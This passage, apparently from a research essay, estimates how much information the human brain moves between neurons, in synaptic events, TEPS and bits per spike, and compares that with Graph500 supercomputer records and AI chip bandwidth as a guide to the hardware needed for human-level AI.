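# Estimating communication inside the human brain as a guide to the hardware for human-level AI

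## Why moving information is a separate hardware requirement

The human brain is the only system known to have human abilities, so forecasts of how much computer hardware human-level AI would need often start by measuring it. Most of this work estimates how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform to match the brain. A smaller body of work estimates the brain's communication, meaning how much information it moves between its parts and how far. Communication is a separate requirement because a computer that can do arithmetic quickly will still run slowly if the numbers it works on arrive too late. The few estimates of the brain's communication are rough, and they draw on counts of the signals between brain cells, information theory, anatomy, the brain's energy use and large computer simulations.

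### Neurons and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and a similar number of other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other cells, and a single fibre, the axon, that carries its own signals away. Some axons are shorter than a millimetre and others cross the whole brain. An axon splits into branches towards its end, and these meet other cells at synapses, junctions where a gap of about 20 nanometres usually separates the two cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, or more than a thousand for each neuron.

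Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different on the two sides, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When inputs from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon and into its branches. At each synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. The expected size of that change is the synapse's weight. Weights change with past activity on both sides of the synapse and are commonly assumed to hold most of what the brain remembers.

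A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. A spike from an average neuron produces more than a thousand synaptic events. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second.

The brain also sends signals without spikes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists hormone-like molecules that diffuse between cells, direct electrical contacts, electric fields and signalling by non-neuronal cells. Most of these are slower than spikes, less precise in where they go, or rarer. Carlsmith therefore thinks it plausible that they carry little information compared with axons and dendrites, though he infers this from their speed and precision, not from measurements.

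### Memory, communication and operations

Computer scientists use many formal models of computation, but the resources involved tend to fall into the same broad groups. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, notes from conversations with an AI researcher then at OpenAI, lists them as memory (the data a computer can store), communication (how much information it can send between its parts) and the number of operations it can perform. The usual measure of operations is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The measure of communication is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can move per second, in bits or eight-bit bytes.

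In an ordinary computer the data sit in memory chips and the arithmetic happens in a processor, so every number has to make the trip between them. The rate at which the processor can read and write its memory is its memory bandwidth. Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out whether arithmetic or bandwidth sets the speed of a program. Kwack (2026), in *Roofline Performance Model*, a training course at Argonne National Laboratory, gives it in this form:

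speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (operations per byte × bandwidth)

The formula assumes that the machine can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines the total time. "Operations per byte" is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves. Kwack's example is a loop that takes a number, multiplies it by a constant, adds a second number and stores the result. Each pass performs 2 operations and moves 24 bytes (two numbers read and one written, at 8 bytes each), which is 0.083 operations per byte. According to Kwack, a typical machine running at peak speed can perform 5 to 10 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A machine with a ratio of 5 would run this loop at one sixtieth of its peak speed, with its arithmetic units idle the rest of the time.

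On AI chips the ratio is much higher. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning hardware, lists Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s and 3.35 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth. Dividing the first by the second gives about 295 operations per byte, the point at which the two limits meet. The roofline formula then gives these ceilings for the H100.

| Operations per byte fetched | Speed that bandwidth allows (trillion FLOP/s) | Speed the chip can reach (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
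|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 335 | 335 | 34% |
| 295 | 988 | 988 | about 100% |
| 1,000 | 3,350 | 989 | 100% |

Doubling a chip's bandwidth would double the speed of a program in the top three rows, while doubling its arithmetic would have no effect. More and more programs have moved into those rows because manufacturers have improved arithmetic faster than memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's processors grew by a factor of 80 between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth grew by only 17, so a program needed nearly five times as many operations per byte to keep such a processor busy at the end of that decade. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of current chips, concludes that memory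 bandwidth, memory capacity and the energy needed to move data affect the speed of language models more than arithmetic does.

### What an estimate in FLOP/s leaves open

Estimates of the brain's computation go back at least to 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann put it at about 10^11 bits per second. The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate and by an assumed amount of computation per synaptic event. The versions that Carlsmith collected range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. The roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated the computation needed to do what the retina does, then scaled up to about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation gave figures from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model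 of groups of neurons to 10^43 for a model of individual molecules. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance of tasks. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

These figures assume an idealised computer. To isolate the arithmetic, Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory, bandwidth and everything else it needs to keep all its arithmetic units working, without large overheads. He also rules out the opposite extreme, such as a memory so vast that it could hold a ready-made answer to every possible input and leave nothing to calculate. As he acknowledges, his estimates therefore don't show which actual computers could match a person. Without enough storage or fast enough delivery of data, he writes,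 the arithmetic units will be partly useless and partly "inefficiently idle".

Carlsmith's figures can illustrate the size of the gap, although he does not make this calculation. His low-end estimate allows about 1 operation per synaptic event, and elsewhere he treats a synaptic weight as about 1 byte. A computer that fetches the weight from memory whenever a spike arrives would therefore perform one operation per byte, as in the top row of the table. A single H100 reaches Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s at peak speed, but at one operation per byte it reaches only about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of his range.

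At 1 byte each, 10^14 weights fill 100 trillion bytes. By Ma and Patterson's figures, an H100 has five stacks of memory of at most 24 gibibytes each, so storing the weights would take nearly 800 of these chips. Together the chips could read about 2.6 × 10^15 bytes per second from their own memories, more than the 10^13 to 10^15 fetches per second that the low-end estimate implies. But a neuron on one chip would have synapses on hundreds of others, and its spikes would have to travel over the slower links between chips. Consistent with this rough arithmetic, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power.

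### Why AI Impacts proposed measuring communication

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the first detailed argument for using communication as a yardstick. Grace (2015) announced the idea in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, and the group's longer page, *Brain performance in TEPS*, set out the reasoning. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, is the score in a benchmark that times a computer searching a very large graph. The group estimated the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS.

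Its main reason was that communication may be the bottleneck, the resource that runs out first, as it often is in large computers. For all the processors in a machine to reach one another quickly, the number of connections has to grow faster than the number of processors. The problem therefore gets worse with size, and the brain is a large system. The brain also uses a substantial part of its energy to send spikes along axons, and axons seem to make up much of its mass. Brains would presumably have evolved to use those resources elsewhere if communication were of little value.

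The evolutionary part of this argument is weaker than it looks. The fact that the brain devotes so much energy to axons is good evidence that communication is valuable and energy-intensive, but it doesn't show that communication is scarcer than computation. If evolution balanced the two well, an extra unit of energy would bring the same benefit whether it went to communication or computation, and neither would be the bottleneck. AI Impacts also notes that a computer with a different architecture from the brain's might run short of something else.

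A more practical reason was that communication is easier to count. Spikes seem to account for most of the brain's long-distance traffic, and the information in a spike is fairly easy to quantify. Nobody knows in comparable detail how the brain represents its calculations, so it is unclear what should count as one operation. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano also thinks communication may be easier to estimate than computation. AI Impacts added that forecasts in FLOP/s go out of date because engineers who know which calculation a machine will repeat can design chips that do it far faster than a general-purpose processor. It expected smaller gains of this sort for communication, but said it had not investigated the matter. The slower growth of memory bandwidth that Ma and Patterson report is consistent with that expectation.

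The last reason was that an estimate of communication gives a check on the older estimates, all of which concerned computation. AI Impacts called this check only "relatively independent", because it multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate, and most estimates in operations per second start from the same product. If the assumed firing rate is ten times too high, both kinds of estimate will be ten times too high. But the communication estimate avoids the next, more speculative step of deciding how many operations a synaptic event counts as.

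The total communication within the brain seems to have received little attention. AI Impacts remarked at the time that it didn't know of any estimate, though at least one existed. A 2012 paper by Martins and colleagues, included in Carlsmith's survey of the literature, put the information processed at all the brain's synapses at about 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second.

### The brain, a simulation and an AI

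Discussions of this subject often conflate three quantities that could differ by large factors: how much information the brain moves, how much a computer simulating the brain would have to move, and how much an AI with human abilities would have to move.

Better measurements of neurons can settle how much information the brain moves, but how much a simulation moves also depends on the program and the machine. AI Impacts treats its estimate of the brain's communication as a lower bound for any simulation detailed enough to include neurons' connections and firing, since the computer would have to pass along every signal that the brain does. That is right for a program that handles each synaptic event separately. The traffic on a particular wire can still be lower, because a computer can send one copy of a spike to a processor, which distributes it to a thousand simulated neurons in its own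 memory.

A computer can also have to move much more data than the brain does. In the brain, a synapse's weight is stored and used at the synapse. A conventional computer stores the weight in a memory chip and has to carry it to the processor each time it is used. The amount of data moved also depends on the level of detail being reproduced. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of biophysical detail, and they consider it an open question what level a faithful copy requires. If a faithful copy had to include events inside each neuron, a count of signals between neurons would leave out much of the data it has to move.

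An AI with human abilities need not copy the brain at any level. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to cross a river by studying the only existing bridge. If the bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. If it is steel, it is unclear what number of bricks it corresponds to. Carlsmith was writing about FLOP/s, but the comparison applies equally to communication. Christiano thinks the brain's method is probably close to the most efficient one for at least some of the very wide range of tasks people can do, and that some of those tasks use much of the brain's capacity. If so, the brain's figures would be closer to the true minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and Christiano made it about computing power, so applying it to communication takes a further assumption.

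### Events, bits and distance

Estimates also differ in what they count. The simplest unit is the event, either a spike or a synaptic event, but some estimates use bits. Converting events to bits requires knowing how much information a spike carries and deciding whether to count that information once, where the neuron sends it (source bits), or at every synapse that receives it (delivered bits). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a spike carries 10 bits and reaches 1,000 synapses. It then counts as 1 spike, 1,000 synaptic events, 10 source bits or 10,000 delivered bits. Two estimates could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand even if they assume the same biological facts.

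The choice of unit matters for hardware because computers move single bytes inefficiently. According to Ma and Patterson, the smallest amount that memory delivers in one read is 32 bytes for the fast memory on the newest AI chips and 4,096 bytes for flash storage. A program that needs a single 1-byte weight from a random place in that fast memory therefore moves 32 bytes to get it. In the example of the 800 chips, 10^15 scattered fetches per second at 32 bytes each would need about twelve times the bandwidth that those chips have. Programmers can avoid part of this waste by storing together the weights that one spike needs. Ma and Patterson also write that in networks of chips, the delay on each message matters more than bandwidth when messages are small and frequent. Spikes are messages of this kind, so a total in bits alone would understate the load they put on a network.

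Counting events or bits leaves out distance. Sending ten bits 100 millimetres takes a hundred times as much axon as sending them 1 millimetre, though the number of bits is the same. Multiplying bits by distance captures the difference. Computers also store data at different distances from the arithmetic units, with small, fast memories nearby and large, slow ones further away. In another of Kwack's examples, a calculation on a three-dimensional grid uses 64 bytes at each point. If the nearby memories work ideally, only 16 of those bytes come from main memory, because the rest are still in the nearby memories from earlier steps. The amount of data the program moves therefore depends on where along the route one measures it.

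The same problem arises in the brain, and it gets worse as distances shrink. Information also moves within a single cell, along its dendrites and between its molecules. Christiano observes in Open Philanthropy's notes that communication and computation become hard to tell apart at short enough range, since even a multiplication inside a chip consists mostly of moving signals from one transistor to the next. An estimate of the brain's total communication therefore needs a stated minimum distance over which movement of information counts.

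## Counting the signals that cross synapses

Counting synaptic events sets the minimum distance for communication at the gap between two neurons, so only signals that pass from one neuron to another count. The measure is also convenient for comparing brains with machines, because engineers already rank supercomputers by a similar quantity, traversed edges per second (TEPS).

### How the Graph500 benchmark works

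The benchmark searches a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) connected by lines (edges). In a graph of a social network, the vertices are people and the edges are friendships. According to Graph500's *The Graph 500 List*, the ranking began in 2010 because existing benchmarks gave engineers little useful information about how well a supercomputer would handle data-intensive work, much of which relies on graph algorithms.

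The benchmark has five steps, which AI Impacts takes from the official specification:

1. The computer generates a random list of edges. The number of vertices is a power of two, and there are 16 edges for each vertex.
2. It builds a graph in memory from the list.
3. It picks 64 random starting vertices, each with at least one edge.
4. From each starting vertex it runs a breadth-first search. The search finds all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all of their neighbours, and so on outwards. For every vertex it reaches, it records a "parent", the vertex it came from.
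5. It checks that the recorded parents form a correct search tree.

The checks are strict. *854.graph500 s* documents the version of Graph500 that the benchmarking body SPEC includes in its processor tests. The program confirms, among other things, that the tree has a single root, that it contains each vertex only once, and that connected vertices are never more than one level apart.

The score in TEPS is the number of edges in the graph divided by the time one search takes. In June 2020, for example, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku searched a graph of 1.1 trillion vertices and 17.6 trillion edges in about a quarter of a second, as Channel Drive's *Fujitsu RIKEN win international accolades with supercomputer Fugaku* reported. Dividing gives about 70 trillion TEPS, and the score on the Graph500 (2020) certificate was 70.98 trillion.

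A breadth-first search involves almost no arithmetic. It mostly looks up vertices whose data could be anywhere in the machine, so the score depends mainly on memory and the network between processors. The resulting ranking differs from the TOP500, which ranks machines by arithmetic speed. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) lists Fugaku as seventh on the TOP500 but second on Graph500.

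### Synapses times firing rate

Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain. AI Impacts instead treats the brain as a graph that is already in use, with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and counts each synaptic event as one traversed edge:

brain TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second at each synapse

Grace writes that the second number has been too hard to discover, so the estimate uses the average firing rate of neurons in its place. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the two ends of the range are:

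- low: 1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS
- high: 3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The high estimate is 36 times the low one. Uncertainty about the number of synapses contributes a factor of 1.8 and uncertainty about the firing rate a factor of 20, so a better estimate of the firing rate would narrow the range far more than a better synapse count. The brain's energy use puts some limits on the firing rate.

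The estimate describes the brain's ordinary traffic, whereas a Graph500 score describes a computer's peak performance after engineers have tuned it for the test. Neurons can fire much faster than average for short periods, so the brain's peak capacity would be higher than this estimate. But AI Impacts points out that a computer with a given score can hold many different graphs and send signals through any of them, while no one knows how to use a brain so flexibly.

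### What a traversal and a synaptic event have in common

Comparing the two numbers assumes that following an edge is enough to reproduce the effect of a spike at a synapse. AI Impacts accepts this could be wrong if the exact timing of a spike carries extra information. One of the page's authors expected the difference to be less than about a factor of two, reasoning that doubling the number of distinguishable moments at which a neuron can fire adds only one bit to the message. The group had not investigated this question, and measurements of the information in spikes are a better guide than this argument.

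The computer probably moves more raw data per edge than the brain does per synapse. According to *Performance of the Supercomputer Fugaku for Breadth-First Search in Graph500 Benchmark* (Nakao, Ueno and colleagues, 2021), if the program that ran on Fugaku used only the simplest form of search, its processes would exchange four 64-bit words, or 32 bytes, for every edge in the graph. Those words identify the vertices at each end. A spike needs no address because the axon already leads to its destination.

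A synaptic event, however, takes more work to process than a step in the breadth-first search. The search only checks whether it has already reached a vertex, while a program that simulates a synapse also has to read the synapse's weight and add it to the receiving neuron's input. Graph500's second test finds the shortest path from one vertex to all the others, so it has to use a length for each edge. That test is closer to what a synapse does, but the comparison with the brain uses breadth-first search scores.

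The search also has no deadline for any single message, so a program can hold messages back and send them in large batches. NVIDIA, whose processors hold the current record, says this batching uses the network more efficiently. A simulation that keeps pace with the brain can't wait as long, because a late spike can change what the receiving neuron does. A machine could therefore reach the brain's TEPS on the benchmark and still fail to deliver the same number of spikes on time.

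### Edges that count towards the score but that the search skips

AI Impacts describes the benchmark as sending information across every edge of the graph, but the fastest programs avoid doing this. Nakao and colleagues explain the method these programs use, a hybrid of two ways of searching that is common among Graph500 entries.

In the "top-down" approach, the program checks every neighbour of each vertex it reached in the previous round. Once it has covered much of the graph, most of these checks are wasted because it has already reached most of the neighbours. In the "bottom-up" approach, the program takes each vertex it has not yet reached and checks that vertex's neighbours until it finds one reached in the previous round, which it records as the vertex's parent. If a vertex has 32 neighbours and the third one qualifies, the program skips the other 29. The hybrid uses the top-down approach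 while the set of newly reached vertices is small and the bottom-up approach when it is large.

The score still includes the edges that the program never checked. Fugaku's 2020 score of 70.98 trillion TEPS, for example, is all 17.6 trillion edges divided by the search time.

None of these sources reports how many edges a record run examines, but we can estimate a rough minimum. The search has to find one parent for each vertex it reaches, and the graph has 16 edges per vertex. If every check found a parent, the search would examine about one edge in 16, or fewer, because it never reaches the vertices that have no edges. Real searches examine more, because many checks fail before one succeeds.

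Some scores are hard to explain unless the computer skips many edges. The efficiency ranking in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) includes a single computer at Hunan University with 64 processor cores and a score of 1.845 trillion TEPS, or 29 billion edges per second per core. A core of this kind runs at roughly 2 to 3 billion cycles per second, so without skipping it would have to process about ten or more edges per cycle.

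The brain has no equivalent shortcut, because a spike travels to all of a neuron's synapses, whether or not the receiving neurons have already had enough input to fire. A simulation that handles each synaptic event separately has to process all of these events too. Graph500 scores therefore overstate the number of synaptic events a computer could deliver, possibly by a factor of about ten. This is probably the most serious problem with the comparison, and AI Impacts doesn't list it among its assumptions.

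### Busy neurons and signals inside neurons

The total rate of signals crossing synapses is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's firing rate times its number of outgoing synapses. Multiplying the total number of synapses by the average firing rate of neurons is a good estimate only if busy neurons have about as many outgoing synapses as quiet ones. The estimate is too low if busy neurons have more synapses than average and too high if they have fewer. AI Impacts assumed that the average rates for neurons and synapses are similar and left the question for later work.

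To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a tenth of the neurons send half of all spikes. The true number of synaptic events is then 36% higher than the simple product if each of these busy neurons has twice as many outgoing synapses as the other neurons, and 21% lower if each has half as many. Even if the busy neurons had nearly all the synapses in the brain, the true figure would be only five times the simple product, because they send only half of the spikes. A more uneven division of spikes would allow a larger error, but for moderate differences the effect is small next to the factor of 20 in the firing rate.

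Leaving out signals inside neurons can only make the estimate too low. AI Impacts defends the omission by saying that essentially all long-distance communication in the brain seems to take place between neurons, and that this is a substantial share of the total. Both claims are impressions rather than measurements. How much the omission matters depends on the hardware. If a computer keeps all the data for a neuron on one processor, signals inside the neuron add traffic between that processor and its memory, but not between processors, where communication is usually slowest.

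### The shape and size of the graph

The graphs in the benchmark are quite different from the brain. When AI Impacts made its estimate, the largest graph had about 2 × 10^12 vertices, roughly twenty times the number of neurons in the brain, and an average of 32 edges per vertex. AI Impacts estimated that neurons have an average of 3,600 to 6,400 synapses each, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses and rounding the number of neurons up to 10^11. Using 86 billion neurons raises the range to about 4,200 to 7,400.

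AI Impacts argues that this matters less than it seems to. A cluster of ten connected vertices with ten edges each behaves much like one vertex with about ninety edges, since few of the edges are needed to hold the cluster together. The work therefore depends on the number of edges and how often the machine follows them. AI Impacts expects the work to grow slightly faster than the number of edges, as edges × log(edges), because a larger graph needs longer addresses. For a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses, the logarithm adds only 5 to 7% to the work per edge, compared with the graph in the current record run.

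The argument is reasonable for a search that follows every edge, but weaker for the hybrid search, which needs only one parent per vertex however many edges the vertex has. In a graph with 32 edges per vertex, the program can skip many of them, and with several thousand per vertex it could skip nearly all. A computer might therefore score very high on a graph shaped like the brain without being any better at simulating a brain.

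The arrangement of the edges also affects how hard a graph is to process. Graph500 uses a Kronecker graph, in which a few vertices have a very large number of edges and most have only a few. AI Impacts thinks that random graphs like this are especially hard, so a brain with more local connections should be somewhat easier to handle. That seems right for communication between processors, since a computer could put neighbouring neurons on the same processor. But engineers also exploit the unevenness of the benchmark's graph. Nakao and colleagues renumber the vertices so that those with the most edges, which the program uses most often, are close together in memory.

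Graph size also affects the score. The Hunan computer's graph has 2^26 vertices and about a billion edges, while the brain has at least 160,000 times as many synapses. The combined score of ten such computers would match the low end of the brain estimate, but they would have searched ten small, separate graphs. Scores are a useful guide to the brain only when the graph is similar in size to the brain's network.

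### The record since 2014

When AI Impacts published its estimate, the leading machine was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 23.8 trillion TEPS. The estimate for the brain ranged from slightly less than Sequoia's score to 27 times that score. The table lists the record scores from then on. The last column gives the brain estimate divided by each score. The number of edges is 16 times the number of vertices.

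| List | Machine | Trillion TEPS | Trillion edges in the graph | Brain estimate ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 23.8 | 35 | 0.8 to 27 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku, 92,160 nodes | 71.0 | 18 | 0.25 to 9.0 |
| November 2020 | Fugaku, 158,976 nodes | 103.0 | 35 | 0.17 to 6.2 |
| June 2023 | Fugaku | 137.1 | 70 | 0.13 to 4.7 |
| June 2025 | Fugaku, 152,064 nodes | 204.1 | 141 | 0.09 to 3.1 |
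| November 2025 | 8,192 H100 processors | 410 | 35 | 0.04 to 1.6 |

The record hardly changed between Sequoia and Fugaku. Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, led nine lists in a row until June 2019, and the score Fugaku overtook was 31.3 trillion, according to Channel Drive. Fugaku then held first place for five years, on eleven consecutive lists up to June 2025, according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025).

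Fugaku's score almost doubled between November 2020 and June 2025, even though the later run used slightly fewer of the same processors. The certificate from Graph500 (2023) records an intermediate score of 137.1 trillion. Most of the improvement presumably came from better software, although the later runs also used larger graphs.

The H100 results show the same thing over a shorter period. On Graph500's June 2025 list, one of NVIDIA's own H100 clusters scored 94 billion TEPS per node, and a cluster in Dallas run by the cloud company CoreWeave scored 248 billion. Five months later, the record run, also in Dallas, reached about 400 billion per node. A Graph500 score therefore measures a machine together with its program, and a low score may only mean that nobody has written a good program for that machine.

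NVIDIA attributes the November 2025 record largely to a change in how the processors exchange data. The program sends small "active messages" that trigger computation where the data are already stored, instead of moving pieces of the graph to the processors that need them. Earlier programs used this technique on ordinary processors, with hundreds of threads sending messages at once, while the new one runs it entirely on graphics processors, with hundreds of thousands of threads. This is somewhat closer to how the brain works, where a short signal travels to the synapse and the synapse's weight stays in place.

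By this measure the brain performs at between 4% and 156% of the 2025 record, so the best machine is well above most of the range. If the record run examined only one edge in 16 and skipped the rest, it followed about 26 trillion edges per second, and the brain estimate would be between 0.7 and 25 times that. The brain compared similarly with Sequoia's official score in 2014. The true ratio is probably somewhere between those based on the official record and the adjusted rate.

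The record graph is also smaller than the brain. It has 35 trillion edges, and by AI Impacts's figures, the brain has five to nine times as many synapses. Fugaku's June 2025 graph was much closer in size, with 141 trillion edges, or 44% to 78% of the synapse count. Fugaku's lower score may therefore be better evidence that a computer can handle a graph of roughly the brain's size at a rate within the brain's range.

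The H100 cluster traverses its whole graph in 0.086 seconds, which amounts to using each edge nearly 12 times a second. An average synapse receives between 0.1 and 2 spikes a second. The brain has many more connections than the benchmark graph and uses each one much less often, so a machine that copied its wiring would need more memory for the same amount of traffic.

The record may have risen since the November 2025 list, which was still the latest in the Graph500 website's menu on 19 June 2026. Entries for the next list were due by 1 June.

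### The 2015 cost forecast

AI Impacts also estimated that a billion TEPS cost $0.26 an hour in 2015. At that price, matching the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 billion TEPS would have cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. By comparison, it estimated that running a large supercomputer cost $2,000 to $40,000 an hour, including the purchase price spread over three years.

The forecast asked when this cost would fall to $100 an hour, roughly the price of a well-paid person. The group guessed that a dollar would buy ten times as many TEPS every four years. The low estimate had to fall by a factor of 47 and the high estimate by a factor of 1,700, which gives:

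- low: 4 × log10(47) = 6.7 years
- high: 4 × log10(1,700) = 12.9 years

AI Impacts published its estimate in May 2015, so the cost should have reached $100 an hour in early 2022 if the low estimate is right and in early 2028 if the high one is. The group rounded the range to seven to fourteen years in its summary, which extends it to 2029. Grace called the growth rate a "fairly wild guess". She also noted that older estimates of the brain's computation implied earlier dates: Moravec's figure implied that hardware at $100 an hour already existed, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's implied that it would arrive in about four years.

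The forecast can be checked against the 2025 record, in which each H100 contributed about 50 billion TEPS. At that rate, matching the brain would take between 360 and 12,800 H100s. For the total to stay under $100 an hour, each processor would have to cost less than 28 cents an hour if 360 were enough, and less than 1 cent if 12,800 were needed. Over three years, 28 cents an hour adds up to about $7,300, which would have to cover the processor and its share of the network, building and electricity.

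If an H100 rented for a hypothetical $2 an hour, the brain's TEPS would cost between about $720 and $25,600 an hour. On that assumption, the low end of the forecast was wrong, because the cost in late 2025 was still seven times the target, more than three years after it should have reached it. The high end could still prove right, but the cost would have to fall more than 250-fold by 2028.

The predicted growth rate also looks too optimistic. At that rate, a dollar would have bought about 420 times as many TEPS in November 2025 as in May 2015. To match that, an H100 would have had to cost about 3 cents an hour. At $2 an hour, the improvement is only 6.5-fold, or a factor of ten every 13 years. At $1 an hour, it would be a factor of ten about every nine years. Newer processors than the H100 may be cheaper per TEPS, and the fastest machine in the world is not necessarily the best value, so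 the real trend could be better, though it would have to be much better to match the forecast.

Memory raises the cost further for a machine that stores the brain's whole graph. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, or 5 bytes in practice. With 1 byte for the weight, each synapse takes 6 bytes, and the whole brain takes 1.1 to 1.9 × 10^15 bytes. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the graph would fill between about 13,500 and 24,000 of them, though compression could reduce the number. At the low end of the TEPS estimate, 360 processors could handle the traffic, which would cost $720 an hour at the assumed $2 per processor. Storing the connections would take more than 35 times as many processors and cost at least $27,000 an hour.

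## Measuring the information in spikes

The TEPS estimate counts every synaptic event as one unit, however much information it carries. Engineers rate memory and network links in bits per second, so comparing the brain with this hardware requires estimating how many bits a spike carries. Neuroscientists have worked on this problem since Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

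Entropy measures how uncertain a message is before it arrives. If each possible message i has probability p(i), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(i) × log2 p(i)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses has an entropy of 0.011 bits per toss, because the result is almost always tails. A neuron that fires about once a second is like the second coin, since the chance of a spike in any given millisecond is about one in a thousand.

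Part of a neuron's entropy is noise. If an experimenter shows an animal the same moving pattern twice, a neuron in its visual system will produce slightly different spikes each time. Repeating the pattern many times gives a measure of this variation, called the noise entropy. Subtracting it from the total leaves the mutual information, which is how much the spikes reveal about what the animal saw:

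mutual information = total entropy − noise entropy

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate of mutual information it can reach with any input. Neurons rarely operate at capacity, as Zheng and Meister (2024) point out in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review of information rates in the nervous system and in behaviour. For example, a light-sensitive cell in the eye conveys little when the light hardly changes. Entropy, mutual information and capacity can therefore be quite different for the same neuron, and published figures for the brain use all three.

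### How many bits a spike could carry

Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, studied what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse's brain. They used a simple formula for the entropy of a neuron's spikes. It divides time into steps of 1 millisecond and treats each step as an independent coin toss that produces either a spike or no spike:

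H = [−P × log2 P − (1 − P) × log2(1 − P)] × f

Here f is the number of steps per second (1,000) and P is the chance of a spike in one step, which equals the firing rate divided by f. At 5 spikes per second, P is 0.005. The two terms in the brackets are 0.0382 and 0.0072, which add up to 0.0454 bits per step, or 45 bits per second. At 1 spike per second the terms are 0.0100 and 0.0014, which gives about 11 bits per second.

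The table applies the formula to other firing rates. The last column replaces the millisecond steps with microsecond steps.

| Spikes per second | Bits per second (1 ms steps) | Bits per spike (1 ms steps) | Bits per spike (1 µs steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 14.7 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 20.4 |
| 5 | 45 | 9.1 | 19.1 |
| 40 | 242 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

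A spike from a quiet neuron carries more bits than one from a busy neuron because it is more surprising. Busy neurons still have more entropy per second, but entropy grows more slowly than firing rate.

Finer timing adds surprisingly little information. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano reasons that a neuron firing about once a second can spike in any of 1,000 milliseconds, so specifying which one takes log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. With microsecond precision there are a million possible moments, and specifying one takes about 20 bits. (The formula gives slightly more in both cases because it also includes the uncertainty about how many spikes will occur.) Each halving of the time step adds one bit per spike, and a thousandfold improvement takes only about ten halvings. For neurons that fire a few times a second or less, even a thousandfold error in the assumed precision would therefore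 change the estimate by no more than about a factor of two. The effect is larger for neurons that fire hundreds of times a second, but their spikes are so close together that microsecond timing would have to survive a great deal of noise.

The formula counts every distinguishable spike pattern as information, including patterns that arise by chance, and it can't show how precisely the brain times its spikes. Researchers need recordings to separate the useful information from the noise.

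### Recordings from the blowfly

Many of the most careful measurements come from H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system. It fires faster when the scene moves horizontally in one direction and slower when the scene moves in the other, which helps the fly steer.

Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, analysed recordings from a neuron in a fly held still in front of a screen. The screen showed vertical stripes of random brightness that moved left and right in a random walk. The researchers divided the recording into steps of 3 milliseconds and treated each short run of steps as a "word". They calculated the total entropy from the frequencies of the different words, without assuming anything about what the neuron was encoding. They calculated the noise entropy from how much the words at each moment varied across repeated showings of the same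 movement.

The main difficulty was collecting enough data. A 100-millisecond window has about 200,000 likely words, and observing each even once would take more than three hours. The researchers instead measured shorter windows, extrapolated to longer ones and checked the results against mathematical upper and lower bounds.

The neuron's total entropy was 157 bits per second, of which 78 bits per second, or 1.8 bits per spike, was information about the movement. With finer time steps, the information reached 90 bits per second. Marblestone and colleagues give the corresponding entropy as up to about 180 bits per second.

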